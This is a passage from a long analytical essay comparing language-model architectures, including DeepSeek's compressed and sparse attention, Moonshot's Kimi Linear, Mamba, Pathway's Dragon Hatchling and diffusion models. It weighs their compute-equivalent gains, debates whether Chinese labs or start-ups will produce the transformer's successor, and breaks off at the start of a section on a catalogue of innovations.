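V3 has 61 layers and uses two bytes per number, so each token takes 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes. Standard attention with V3's 128 heads would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every head, or 128 × 2 × 128 × 61 × 2 = 3,997,696 bytes, which is 57 times as much. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens takes about 9 gigabytes instead of 512.

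That comparison overstates the design's advantage, because most developers had already stopped using standard attention. In Llama 3.1 405B, groups of heads share their keys and values, which reduces the cache to 516,096 bytes per token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives totals for 128,000 tokens of 66.1 gigabytes for the Llama model and 8.8 for DeepSeek-V2. Part of the difference is due to Llama having more layers (126). Per layer, V3 stores 1,152 bytes per token and Llama stores 4,096, so the compression itself reduces the cache by a factor of about 3.6.

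The saving causes little loss of quality. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes performance as comparable to that of standard attention. Comparable performance from a similar amount of training means a compute-equivalent gain of about 1, so the design makes a model much cheaper to run but not much cheaper to train.

### Moonshot: linear attention that corrects itself

Moonshot went further and replaced most of the attention layers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, describe a hybrid model whose main part is a form of linear attention called Kimi Delta Attention. Each head keeps a table S of 128 rows and 128 columns, which stays the same size however long the text is. For every token the model does four things:

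1. It multiplies each row of the table by that row's own decay factor, a number between 0 and 1, so that old information fades.
2. It uses the token's key k to look up the value that the table now holds for that key.
3. It subtracts this from the token's actual value v.
4. It writes a fraction β of the difference back into the table under the same key.

With the decay factors collected in α, the update is:

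S′ = Diag(α) S_{t−1}

S_t = S′ + β k (v − S′ᵀk)ᵀ

Suppose a table has two rows of one number each, 0.8 and 0.5. Decay factors of 1 and 0.5 change these to 0.8 and 0.25. The next token's key points to the first row, and its value is 0.2. The stored number is 0.6 too high, so with β at 0.5 the model removes half the error, which lowers the number to 0.5, and leaves the second row unchanged. Google's Titans corrects its memory in a similar way.

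Kimi Delta Attention extends Gated DeltaNet, a linear attention method from researchers at MIT and Nvidia. Gated DeltaNet applies a single decay factor to each head's whole table, so in the example above it would have to fade both rows equally. Kimi Delta Attention gives each row its own factor, which lets the model forget one thing and keep another.

A table of fixed size still can't hold everything in a long text, so Moonshot kept one layer of full attention, in DeepSeek's compressed form, for every three linear ones. It chose this ratio by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On held-out text, full attention alone scored 5.77, the 3:1 mixture 5.65, a 7:1 mixture 5.70 and a 15:1 mixture 5.82. Using full attention in one layer out of four or eight therefore worked better than using it in every layer, but one in sixteen was too few.

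The main comparison used three models of 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, which Moonshot trained in the same way on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. *Kimi Linear* gives these scores, among others:

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| RULER (retrieval from long texts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
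| Frames (combining facts from several documents) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of the long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Only one layer in four needs a cache that grows with the length of the text, which cuts the cache by up to 75%. At a million tokens, the model generates text up to six times as fast as the full-attention version and processes a prompt 2.9 times as fast. Between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, both versions process prompts at about the same speed.

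Moonshot also measured the gain in training efficiency by training each design at five sizes. Kimi Linear's compute-equivalent gain was about 1.16. By the six-operations rule, the runs used from about 1.5 × 10²⁰ to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. This range is less than tenfold, which is too narrow to show whether the gain grows with compute. The training texts were 4,096 tokens long, so the experiment also left out the long texts on which linear attention helps most.

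In July 2026 Moonshot used the design at a much larger scale, in three of every four attention layers of Kimi K3. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active per token, and about 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of its predecessor. That figure also reflects a sparser mixture of experts, better data and training recipes, and Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers' outputs instead of adding them all equally. In a separate experiment, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Attention Residuals matched the ordinary design with 20% less training compute, a 1.25-fold gain in efficiency.

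K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, with 57 points against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can clearly be very good with linear attention in most of its layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's model, provides some confirmation from outside Moonshot. In its experiments at 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points.

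### Other designs, and a retreat

DeepSeek adopted sparse attention in V3.2 in 2025 and kept it in V4, which it previewed in April 2026. Some V4 layers merge neighbouring tokens into compressed entries and attend to only a selection of them. Other layers compress far more heavily and attend to all the resulting entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a context of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic for each new token and 10% of its cache.

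Five months later the company dropped this mixture. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses only one kind of compressed sparse attention, with several layers sharing the same stored entries. The upper half of the network derives its long-range keys and values from the lower half's output, so most of a prompt can skip the upper half. DeepSeek credits this idea to an earlier design called YOCO. The long-range cache takes up 890 bytes per token, about 1/437 as much as in DeepSeek's first model, partly because each number is now stored in four bits. When the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the arithmetic for each new token rises by only a quarter, which answers much of the original complaint about attention on long texts. DeepSeek still calls V4.1-Flash a mixture-of-experts transformer.

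V4 also introduced manifold-constrained hyper-connections. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that passes to the next layer. Hyper-connections keep several running totals and mix them at every layer with a learned matrix. If the mixing amplifies the signal by 10% at each layer, 60 layers amplify it about 300-fold, and training can break down. DeepSeek makes the entries of each mixing matrix non-negative and rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times, so that every row and column adds up to one. Such a matrix can average the running totals but can't amplify them, and neither can the product of many such matrices.

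Alibaba's hybrid model Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet for its linear layers. Alibaba reported that it beat the older Qwen3-32B at about a tenth of the training cost. Most of that saving probably comes from the mixture of experts, since Qwen3-Next uses 3 billion parameters per token while the older model uses all 32 billion.

The Shanghai company MiniMax released a large hybrid model in January 2025, with seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, but went back to full attention in every layer for its M2 model that October. Its engineers said the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on standard tests but did worse on multi-step reasoning at larger scale. The software for running linear attention was also immature. Moonshot published Kimi Linear within days of M2's release.

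The two results conflict less than they seem to, because MiniMax used fewer full-attention layers and a simpler linear attention that doesn't correct its own errors. Mamba-2, which also lacks that correction, failed every task in Moonshot's small synthetic tests. But Kimi Linear's lower score on Frames is consistent with MiniMax's complaint, because that test requires a model to combine several facts. MiniMax's experience also suggests that results from small models and familiar benchmarks can be a poor guide to an architecture's quality.

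Shanghai AI Laboratory has made the most radical proposal of the group. In a transformer, every layer has its own feed-forward network, and these networks seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. An early layer can't use knowledge stored in a later one until the model has produced a token and started again. *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) proposes one large feed-forward memory that all the attention layers share. The model reads from it repeatedly, refines its internal vectors over several rounds, and then produces several tokens together.

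In one experiment, the laboratory trained a Mobius model and an ordinary transformer, each with 7 billion parameters and 1 billion active, on a trillion tokens. Mobius reached the transformer's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 62.6% of the data. It was therefore 1.6 times as data-efficient, but its compute-equivalent gain would also be 1.6 only if both models used the same amount of arithmetic per token. The laboratory then converted Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B to the new design and trained it further. The converted model scored slightly higher on average than the original and worked nearly four times as fast, mainly because it wrote less. On one algebra question, it used 516 tokens, while the original used 2,364.

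The speed is harder to attribute to the architecture. The converted model was trained on another trillion tokens, then fine-tuned and trained with reinforcement learning, and any of these steps can make answers shorter. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary Qwen model given the same extra training. The laboratory says it has not fully established why the answers are shorter.

### Hassabis's challenge

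In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said on a CNBC podcast that Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind. Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* quotes him as then asking, "can they actually innovate something new, like a new transformer", and he said he didn't think anyone had shown that yet. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he attributed the lack of such breakthroughs more to "mindset" than to technological limits.

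DeepSeek agrees with him about the catching up, and in its own report placed V4 about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. Training on the outputs of American models may partly explain why the gap is so small, though outputs don't reveal a model's architecture.

Hassabis is also right about the new transformer, if that means a gain that grows with scale and reaches at least the tens. The training gains in the published comparisons are nowhere near that:

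| Design | Compute-equivalent gain | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | About 1 | The benefit is memory when running the model |
| Kimi Linear | 1.16 | A narrow range of training runs |
| Attention Residuals | 1.25 | Growth with scale not shown |
| Hyper-connections | About 2 | One model size, and without DeepSeek's constraint |
| Mobius | 1.6, if arithmetic per token is equal | One model size and one test |
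| DeepSeek's sparse attention | Not isolated | The saving grows with the text, not the training run |
| Qwen3-Next | Not isolated | Mixed up with a sparser mixture of experts |

Several of these gains could multiply in a single model. Moonshot's figure of 2.5 for K3 gives an idea of the combined gain, though it includes improvements unrelated to architecture.

But no American laboratory has publicly met this standard since 2017 either. Google did much of the early work on mixture-of-experts transformers, but those look like a refinement, and its Titans and Hope models are small experiments. OpenAI's reasoning models were much more capable, but they came from a new training method. An American company could have a much better architecture that it hasn't disclosed, but in March 2026 Altman bet that one remained to be found, which suggests that OpenAI didn't have it then. Hassabis can fairly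 reply that Google met the standard once, with the transformer, but all eight of its inventors later left. Although Noam Shazeer returned in 2024 to help lead work on Gemini, the transformer is weaker evidence of what Google's present staff can do than it seems.

Chinese laboratories have not produced an advance comparable to the transformer, but this is weak evidence that they can't, because such advances are so rare. Suppose such advances come once a decade on average, Chinese laboratories would produce half of them, and those laboratories have been serious competitors for three years. There would still be an 86% chance that they had produced none so far, compared with 100% if they were incapable of producing one.

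Chinese developers have a stronger record in the second sense of leading, which is training a new design at large scale. By the six-operations rule, the larger V4 model took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is within roughly a factor of ten of the ceiling Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and anyone can inspect the model. American companies may have trained similar or better designs in private, and some also train such designs openly. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) lists Nvidia alongside Moonshot among the developers that have put linear attention into large hybrids.

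### What a shortage of chips encourages

Nearly all of the designs above save memory or arithmetic when a model is running, probably because Chinese developers have less computing power. Lin told the conference that American computing power may exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its supply just to meet delivery commitments. A company in that position benefits immediately from a smaller cache, whereas a new architecture would take years to help and might not work.

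The shortage also slows experiments. By Cotra's square-root rule, a laboratory with the same researchers but a tenth to a hundredth of the computing would make discoveries about three to ten times more slowly. Lin said Qwen's researchers tested ideas on a model of 1.8 billion parameters because they couldn't run every experiment on one of 7 billion. This is sensible, but researchers could miss improvements that appear only in larger models.

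So scarcity seems to explain the refinements well but to give little reason to expect a fundamental advance. Secrecy also skews the comparison with America. Chinese companies publish their efficiency work, but outsiders can't tell how much of the same work OpenAI or Anthropic has done without a shortage to prompt it.

### The AGI-Next panel

The speakers in Beijing were less confident about China's position than many outside admirers. Tang Jie, the founder of the Beijing company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), warned that the success of Chinese open models could mislead people. American companies keep most of their models closed, he said, and "our gap might still be widening". He was still sure that 2026 would bring a new paradigm, by which he meant something broader than an architecture, such as models that keep learning, partly because professors could now take part. Industry once had ten thousand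 times as many chips as a university group, and he thought the ratio had fallen to perhaps ten.

The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the probability "quite high". He said Chinese companies quickly reproduce what others discover and often improve on it, as they did with electric vehicles. Success would depend on advanced chip-making machines and a stronger market for business software, among other things. He worried most about a lack of people willing to take very risky bets. He said Chinese researchers expect to work something out within months once others have shown it can be done, but are reluctant to spend years on problems that may not be solvable, such as long-term memory or continual learning.

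Lin called it a dangerous question. Pressed for a number, he said 20%, and added that this was already very optimistic.

Press reports altered his answer. TechCentral.ie reported it as a chance of "less than 20%" that a Chinese company would surpass the American giants, which changes the number slightly. Other reports described it as the chance that a Chinese company would leapfrog them through fundamental breakthroughs. That is a different event, because Li had asked only who would be ahead, not how they would get there.

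A Chinese company could take the lead without inventing anything fundamental, for example if it obtained enough good chips and ran a known architecture better than anyone else. It could also invent the next architecture, only for an American company with more computing power to build the best model. Lin was pessimistic mainly because of computing power, which matters more for leading than for inventing an architecture. A forecast about invention must also include the chance that anyone succeeds. A forecaster who sees a 40% chance of a new fundamental architecture within five years, and a 35% chance that it comes from China if it appears, would put the chance of a Chinese invention in that period at 14%. Its closeness to Lin's figure would be a coincidence.

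Yao had in effect given different answers to the two questions. Earlier in the discussion, Li had asked him which company in the world was most likely to lead a new paradigm if one emerged in 2027. Yao chose OpenAI, although he thought commercial pressure had weakened its instinct for innovation.

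## The case for start-ups and universities

Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years, saying that the kind of fundamental research he wanted to do was no longer possible there (The Decoder, *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*). His new company, Core Automation, is working on learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and on architectures that scale better than transformers. His complaint is one version of the argument for outsiders, which is that large laboratories depend on a design that works, so its replacement will come from people who, in MIT Technology Review's words, have "far less to lose".

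Llion Jones, who co-invented the transformer and co-founded Sakana AI, thinks the transformer's success has trapped the field in a local optimum, a design that small changes can't improve much even though a very different design would be better. He remembers researchers before 2017 publishing small improvements to recurrent networks, most of which the transformer soon made irrelevant. He also argues that a successor has to be far better than the transformer before the industry will switch.

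As a hypothetical example of the trap, suppose developers have found five refinements to the transformer, each with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5, for a combined gain of about 7.6. A new architecture with a gain of 5 over the original transformer would perform worse than the refined one, and most laboratories would drop it, even if a few years of similar work could have put it ahead. The real handicap is probably smaller, because many refinements also work with new architectures. A new design can use the best training data and algorithms from the start, and Moonshot had no trouble combining linear attention with a mixture of experts.

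Jones's argument supports start-ups as a group much more than it supports any one of them. If a hundred independent groups each had a 0.5% chance of finding a fundamental architecture within five years, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 39%. For three large laboratories with a 10% chance each, it would be 27%. A forecaster could therefore favour the start-ups and still expect every company named below to fail. The 39% figure is generous, though, because it assumes independence, and several of these companies are pursuing the same idea, a fixed-size memory.

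### Running summaries: Mamba, Manifest AI and Liquid AI

The best-tested alternative came from universities. Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao of Princeton published Mamba in December 2023. Earlier state-space models updated their state by the same rule for every token, whereas Mamba computes part of the rule from the token itself. For a state that consists of one number h, and an input x, the update is:

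h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t x_t

If the model sets a to 1 and b to 0, it ignores the token and keeps its memory. If it sets a to 0 and b to 1, it forgets everything else and stores the token. Most tokens get values in between.

Gu and Dao compared Mamba with two kinds of transformer. A Mamba model of about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size from the Pythia series, which were trained on the same data. At up to 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba only matched a transformer with a more modern recipe. The second comparison is fairer, and it implies a compute-equivalent gain of about 1. Mamba had a clearer advantage in generating text, which it did up to five times as fast as a transformer.

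Researchers at Nvidia repeated the comparison in 2024 at 8 billion parameters and up to 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Pure Mamba models matched the transformer on many tests but did worse on tasks that required copying from the prompt, such as finding one person's number in a phone book. A hybrid with attention in only 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. This is good independent evidence for state-space layers, though it supports combining them with attention more than replacing attention.

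Manifest AI, in San Francisco, tries to give the running summary more room. Ordinary attention passes the match between a query q and a key k through an exponential function, so the model has to keep every key for later queries. Manifest's method, power retention, raises the match to a fixed power instead. With a power of two and vectors of two numbers, it uses the identity:

(q·k)² = φ(q)·φ(k), where φ(a, b) = (a², √2ab, b²)

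For q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), the match is 5 and its square is 25. The expanded vectors are (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), whose product is 9 + 12 + 4, also 25. Because φ(k) doesn't depend on the query, the model can add it to a table together with the token's value and then discard the key. With keys of 64 numbers, the table has 2,080 rows, compared with 64 in simple linear attention.

Manifest demonstrated the method by converting existing transformers. It turned the coding model StarCoder into PowerCoder, and it made Brumby by replacing the attention in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and retraining it briefly. According to MIT Technology Review, the company claims that Brumby rivals some versions of Qwen. But Brumby kept most of Qwen's weights, so much of its ability may come from Alibaba's training. The result is better evidence that conversion takes little retraining than that power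 retention would outperform attention if models using each were trained from scratch.

Liquid AI, a spin-off from MIT, sells small hybrid models. About 20% of a recent model consists of transformer layers. An automated system chose this ratio after trying many combinations of layers. In the company's LFM2 models, the other layers are mostly short convolutions, which blend each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. Liquid says its new models match rivals four times their size, including versions of Qwen and Gemma. Users have downloaded the models almost 34 million times, and anyone can check their scores. But good scores wouldn't prove that the architecture is responsible, because a small model can also catch up with a larger one by training on more or better text.

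### Subquadratic and Inception

Subquadratic, a company in Miami, uses sparse attention, and its model chooses which pairs of tokens to compare in each text. The company claims that its version of sparse attention is the first to rival leading models on a handful of tasks, including search and coding, but MIT Technology Review reports that some people in the industry are sceptical. DeepSeek had already used sparse attention in a large, openly documented model in 2025, so whether Subquadratic is first depends on what counts as rivalling the leading models.

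Dotson (2026) reports in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model...* that Subquadratic's Savant model, released on 2 December 2026, accepts 4 million tokens. Full attention would compare 8 trillion pairs in a text of that length, 16 times as many as for a million tokens. But a model can accept a long text and still use it badly. Alex Whedon, the chief executive, told Dotson that business customers usually supply only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens even when a model accepts a million, and that supplying more can improve their applications. That is a claim about a product, and a more informative test would place several related facts far apart in a very long text and compare Savant with a frontier model that searches the same text in pieces.

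Inception's diffusion models generate text, which poses a problem that images don't. An image model can change a blue pixel to red through intermediate colours, but, as Ermon points out, there is nothing between "cat" and "dog". In 2024 Ermon and two Stanford colleagues worked around this by training a network to estimate how much more probable a text would become if one word replaced another. Their model matched OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and was ten times as fast.

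Researchers outside Inception have confirmed that the general approach works at a larger size. In 2025, a group led from Renmin University in Beijing trained an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model from scratch and found it competitive with Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. Google has also built a prototype. These results do not verify Inception's figures for Mercury 3, which costs $0.35 per million output tokens. Hiner also reports that, according to Inception, swarms of Mercury 3 agents made the model 16% faster, on top of improvements by the company's engineers.

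### Pathway and Sakana

Pathway, based in Palo Alto, wants models to reason without putting every step into words. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, says the company began this work because memory and context looked like bottlenecks in 2023 and 2024. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting design as a network of artificial neurons. When one neuron's activity leads to another's, the connection between them grows stronger, a rule known as Hebbian learning. A model with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons, only about 5% of which are active for any one token.

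In the version that runs efficiently on ordinary AI chips, each layer updates a table ρ:

ρ_t = (ρ_{t−1} + v_t x_tᵀ) U

The vector x holds the activity of all the neurons, v is a 256-number summary, and U rotates or fades older entries. This is a form of linear attention with an unusually large memory. The table has 8.4 million numbers per layer in the 25-million-parameter model, compared with 16,384 for each attention head in Kimi Linear.

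Pathway compared the Dragon Hatchling with GPT-2-style transformers at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using the same training data. On a translation task, a variant with additional gates matched the transformer at every size. Transformers have improved a lot since GPT-2, so the baseline is weak. The Dragon Hatchling also reuses the same weights in every layer, so a ten-layer model could do up to ten times as much arithmetic per token as a transformer with the same number of parameters, unless the software skips inactive neurons. Its compute-equivalent gain could therefore be below 1. Pathway has published the code for this version, so other groups can run a fairer comparison.

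Pathway has disclosed less about a newer model. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, report that a system with 150 million parameters solved 118 (29.5%) of the 400 public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which require a solver to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The system had two attempts at each puzzle and cost about $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low setting, solved 34.2% at a listed cost of $0.04 per puzzle. Pathway's system was 57 times cheaper at that price, and 11 times cheaper after OpenAI reduced it.

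Pathway acknowledges that its system specialises in this kind of visual reasoning, whereas the commercial models are general-purpose. The costs aren't directly comparable, since Pathway counted only hardware time and OpenAI's price includes any profit margin. Reviewers from New York University and the company Bielik AI reproduced the 29.5% score, but they co-wrote the paper and had no access to the model's weights. Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret, so outsiders can't retrain the system to find out which part matters.

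Sakana's Continuous Thought Machine, which Jones helped to design and the company published in 2025, also takes ideas from the brain. Each artificial neuron has its own small network that processes the recent history of its inputs. The model runs for a series of internal steps and measures how closely pairs of neurons rise and fall together. These measurements determine where it looks next and what it answers. Sakana tested it on mazes, image recognition and small logical tasks, mostly against LSTMs and simple feed-forward networks. It solved mazes larger than those it was trained on, and it classified about 72% of ImageNet pictures correctly, well short of the best systems. Sakana released the code, but the published tests don't compare the design with a transformer on language, so they are weak evidence of whether it could replace one.

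### What the sudoku result measures

Pathway (2026) announced in March that the Dragon Hatchling had solved 97.4% of about 250,000 extremely hard sudoku puzzles, while leading language models solved none. Pathway presented this as evidence of a basic limit of the transformer.

The puzzles come from a collection called Sudoku-Extreme, introduced in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). According to that paper, a solver has to take back an average of 22 guesses per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for a recent set of handmade puzzles. Pathway took the language models' scores of zero from the same paper instead of running the comparison itself. The models tested were o3-mini-high, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, as *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also notes. They were about a year old when Pathway made its announcement.

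Those models had no special training for the task, whereas Pathway had built a system for sudoku that repeatedly revises a representation of the grid. A fair test of the architecture would give a transformer the same preparation. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) did something close to that in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*. Their transformer has only 800,000 parameters and trained for 13 minutes on one chip, using 1,000 puzzles and rotated and relabelled copies of them. It keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell and runs four attention layers 16 times to cross digits out. When it gets stuck, it guesses, and it starts again if the guess leads to a contradiction.

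Davis and colleagues also tested ordinary language models without access to code:

| System | Prepared for sudoku | Puzzles tested | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway's sudoku system | Yes | About 250,000 | 97.4% |
| Lattice Deduction Transformer | Yes | 422,786 | 99.999% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, writing only the answer | Yes | 256 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro, GPT-5.4 (April 2026) | No | 200 each | 0% |
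| GPT-6.1 Sol (October 2026) | No | 50 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) | No | 50 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October 2026) | No | 50 | 68% |

The second row shows that attention doesn't prevent a network from solving these puzzles. Success seems to depend on repeated computation, since accuracy fell from 99.9% to 48% when Davis and colleagues ran the layers once instead of 16 times. The comparison with Pathway is still imperfect, because the Davis system searches through guesses and Pathway says its own doesn't backtrack.

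The Qwen result partly supports Pathway's view. That model is about a thousand times as large as the small transformer and had sudoku training, yet it failed completely when it had to write the solution directly. Larger models that reason at length in words also failed in April. By October they were solving about half the puzzles, at $0.19 to $1.42 each. With 50 puzzles per model, the scores are rough (the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from about 54% to 79%) but clearly above zero. Reasoning in words is an expensive way to solve sudoku, as Pathway argued, but it was a mistake to treat the zeros as a lasting limit.

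A language model can solve the puzzles more easily by writing a program that puts a permitted digit in an empty cell, moves to the next cell, and goes back whenever no digit fits. Given enough time, the program solves every valid puzzle. Pathway concedes this but calls it escaping the game, and Stamirowska told MIT Technology Review that the aim is to cure cancer, for which "there's not a book". The objection is reasonable if the test is meant to compare what networks can compute internally. But someone choosing a product would let the language model use code, which removes Pathway's advantage.

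Even a high score without code can mislead. The model in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* solved 55% of the extreme puzzles, but *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* found that it failed completely on a puzzle with a single empty cell. A score on one kind of puzzle is a poor substitute for comparing two architectures on the same varied data with the same amount of computing.

### Kaiser's defence of the transformer

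In May 2026 Łukasz Kaiser, another of the transformer's inventors, defended it in a San Francisco debate against Jones, Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI and Adrian Kosowski of Pathway. His opponents' companies do work that reflects three different complaints: that the field has stopped exploring, that transformers need too many computing resources for small devices, and that they reason and remember badly.

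Kaiser's side of the argument has a strong record. Critics have repeatedly identified tasks that transformers couldn't do, and developers have then found ways to do them without replacing the architecture. Sudoku is a small example, and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are a much larger one. Undisclosed design changes may account for some of the improvement, but nobody has shown publicly that a frontier model needed to abandon attention to achieve it.

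Transformers can also adopt features that developers of rival architectures promote. Kaiser helped to design the Universal Transformer, published in 2019, which runs the same layers repeatedly. Davis and colleagues place their sudoku solver in that tradition, and Kosowski and colleagues compare the Dragon Hatchling's shared layers with the Universal Transformer. Repeated internal computation is therefore no reason to give up attention.

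A replacement would also have to do well at many different tasks, because users expect one model to write code, recall a detail from a long document and follow unusual instructions. A laboratory that switched completely to a design like pure Mamba, which is weak at copying from the prompt, would risk losing abilities it already sells for an advantage that nobody has demonstrated at full scale.

The challengers' best reply is that this defence can make the transformer unbeatable by definition. If a model with looped layers, sparse attention or only a few attention layers still counts as a transformer, the word could eventually cover the transformer's successor. But if a looped or mostly linear model were shown to need a thirtieth of the computing at frontier scale, and an even smaller fraction in larger runs, it would be a fundamental advance even if Kaiser could fairly call it a transformer.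 None of the start-ups has published such a result, so Kaiser has the better case on existing evidence. However, Jones's argument is about designs that too few people have explored, and the lack of a winner yet doesn't refute it.

### Could the large laboratories simply absorb the idea?

The main objection to betting on outsiders is that a large laboratory can copy any idea that works. Once a university or start-up has published a better architecture, Google or OpenAI can reproduce it within months, train it with far more computing power and put it in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. On this view, a start-up's freedom to explore helps the whole industry but gives the start-up little chance of leading it.

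What the large laboratories do with an idea after it is invented elsewhere is irrelevant to a forecast of who will first publish the next architecture. The objection is much stronger as a prediction about who will first train that architecture at full scale, since none of these start-ups has reported a training run anywhere near the size of a frontier model's.

Credit is harder to assign when one group absorbs another's design. Kimi K3's linear attention extends Gated DeltaNet, which came from researchers at MIT and Nvidia. If a descendant of Kimi K3's version proved to be a fundamental advance, both Moonshot and those researchers could claim part of the credit. A forecasting question would need to specify how much of the final design has to appear in the first paper.

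Secrecy could delay larger companies' absorption of a new design. Mamba's inventors published their method in full, and Nvidia was testing it at 8 billion parameters within about six months. Pathway has kept the details of BDH-CQ private, which gives competitors less to copy but also prevents outsiders from confirming that the design is worth a large training run. A start-up that needs someone else's computing power to prove its idea would probably have to reveal it first, at least to the company that supplies the chips.

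## Who invented the parts of today's models, and with how much computing

Having to borrow a larger company's chips to prove an idea is a serious handicap only if the proof takes a lot of chips. The case for the frontier laboratories depends partly on proofs needing that many, while the cases for Chinese developers and start-ups are stronger if a few chips are enough. Past inventions give some evidence of how many are needed, because inventors usually publish which models they trained and often name the machines they used.

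### Attention and mixture of experts

In 2014 a neural translation system consisted of two recurrent networks. The first compressed the source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and the second wrote the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the vector was a bottleneck, since it has the same size for a sentence of five words and for one of fifty. Cho and Bengio worked at the Université de Montréal, and Bahdanau at a university in Bremen. Their system keeps a vector for every source word:

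1. One recurrent network reads the sentence forwards and another reads it backwards. Joining their states at word j gives a vector h_j.
2. Before writing word i of the translation, the system uses a small neural network to compare its current state with each h_j, which gives a score.
3. A softmax turns the scores into weights α_ij that add up to one.
4. The system computes the weighted average c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j and uses it to write the next word.

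This is attention, although it still has recurrent networks around it. It also uses a small network to compute scores, whereas the transformer multiplies queries and keys, and multiplication is much faster in practice.

For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the English-to-French BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. Bahdanau and colleagues trained each model on a single graphics chip for between 108 and 252 hours. At the chips' peak speed of roughly 5 trillion operations per second, all five training runs in the paper total at most 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Bahdanau and colleagues also noted that the system has to score every source word for every word it writes. They thought this was acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words but a possible limit on other tasks. Sparse and linear attention now address this drawback.

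Bahdanau and colleagues credit Alex Graves with a similar attention mechanism from 2013, for generating handwriting. His could only move forwards along the text, whereas translation requires jumping back and forth because languages order their words differently.

According to a footnote in Google's transformer paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention and multi-head attention. On English-to-German translation, the paper's smaller model scored 27.3 BLEU after 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training. The best earlier system scored 26.4 after 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. From this comparison and a similar one for French, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 20 to 50.

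That estimate is probably too high, because both of the earlier systems were ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained models and so use a lot of computing for a little extra accuracy. The small transformer scored 1.3 points higher than the best earlier single model for German, with a sixth of the computing. The efficiency gain was therefore more than sixfold, though we can't tell from the scores how much more.

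That single model was also Google's, and it used a mixture of experts. Robert Jacobs and colleagues had introduced the idea in 1991. A gating network G looks at the input x and gives each expert network E_i a weight, and the output is the weighted sum:

y = Σ_i G(x)_i E_i(x)

In the early form every expert processed every input, so doubling the number of experts doubled the work. In January 2017, Shazeer and colleagues at Google published *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, in which the gate gives nearly all experts a weight of zero and the model skips those experts. For very large numbers of experts, one gate chooses a group and a second gate chooses experts within it. The paper combined this method with LSTMs, as the transformer was not published until five months later.

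Academic researchers did much of the early work on both ideas, and Google later found versions that ran well on large numbers of chips. Some people took part in both stages, including Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on the 1991 and 2017 mixture-of-experts papers.

### Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations

Two famous examples can't show who usually invents the parts of a language model. Barnett (2025) took a more systematic approach in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether limits on computing would slow algorithmic progress.

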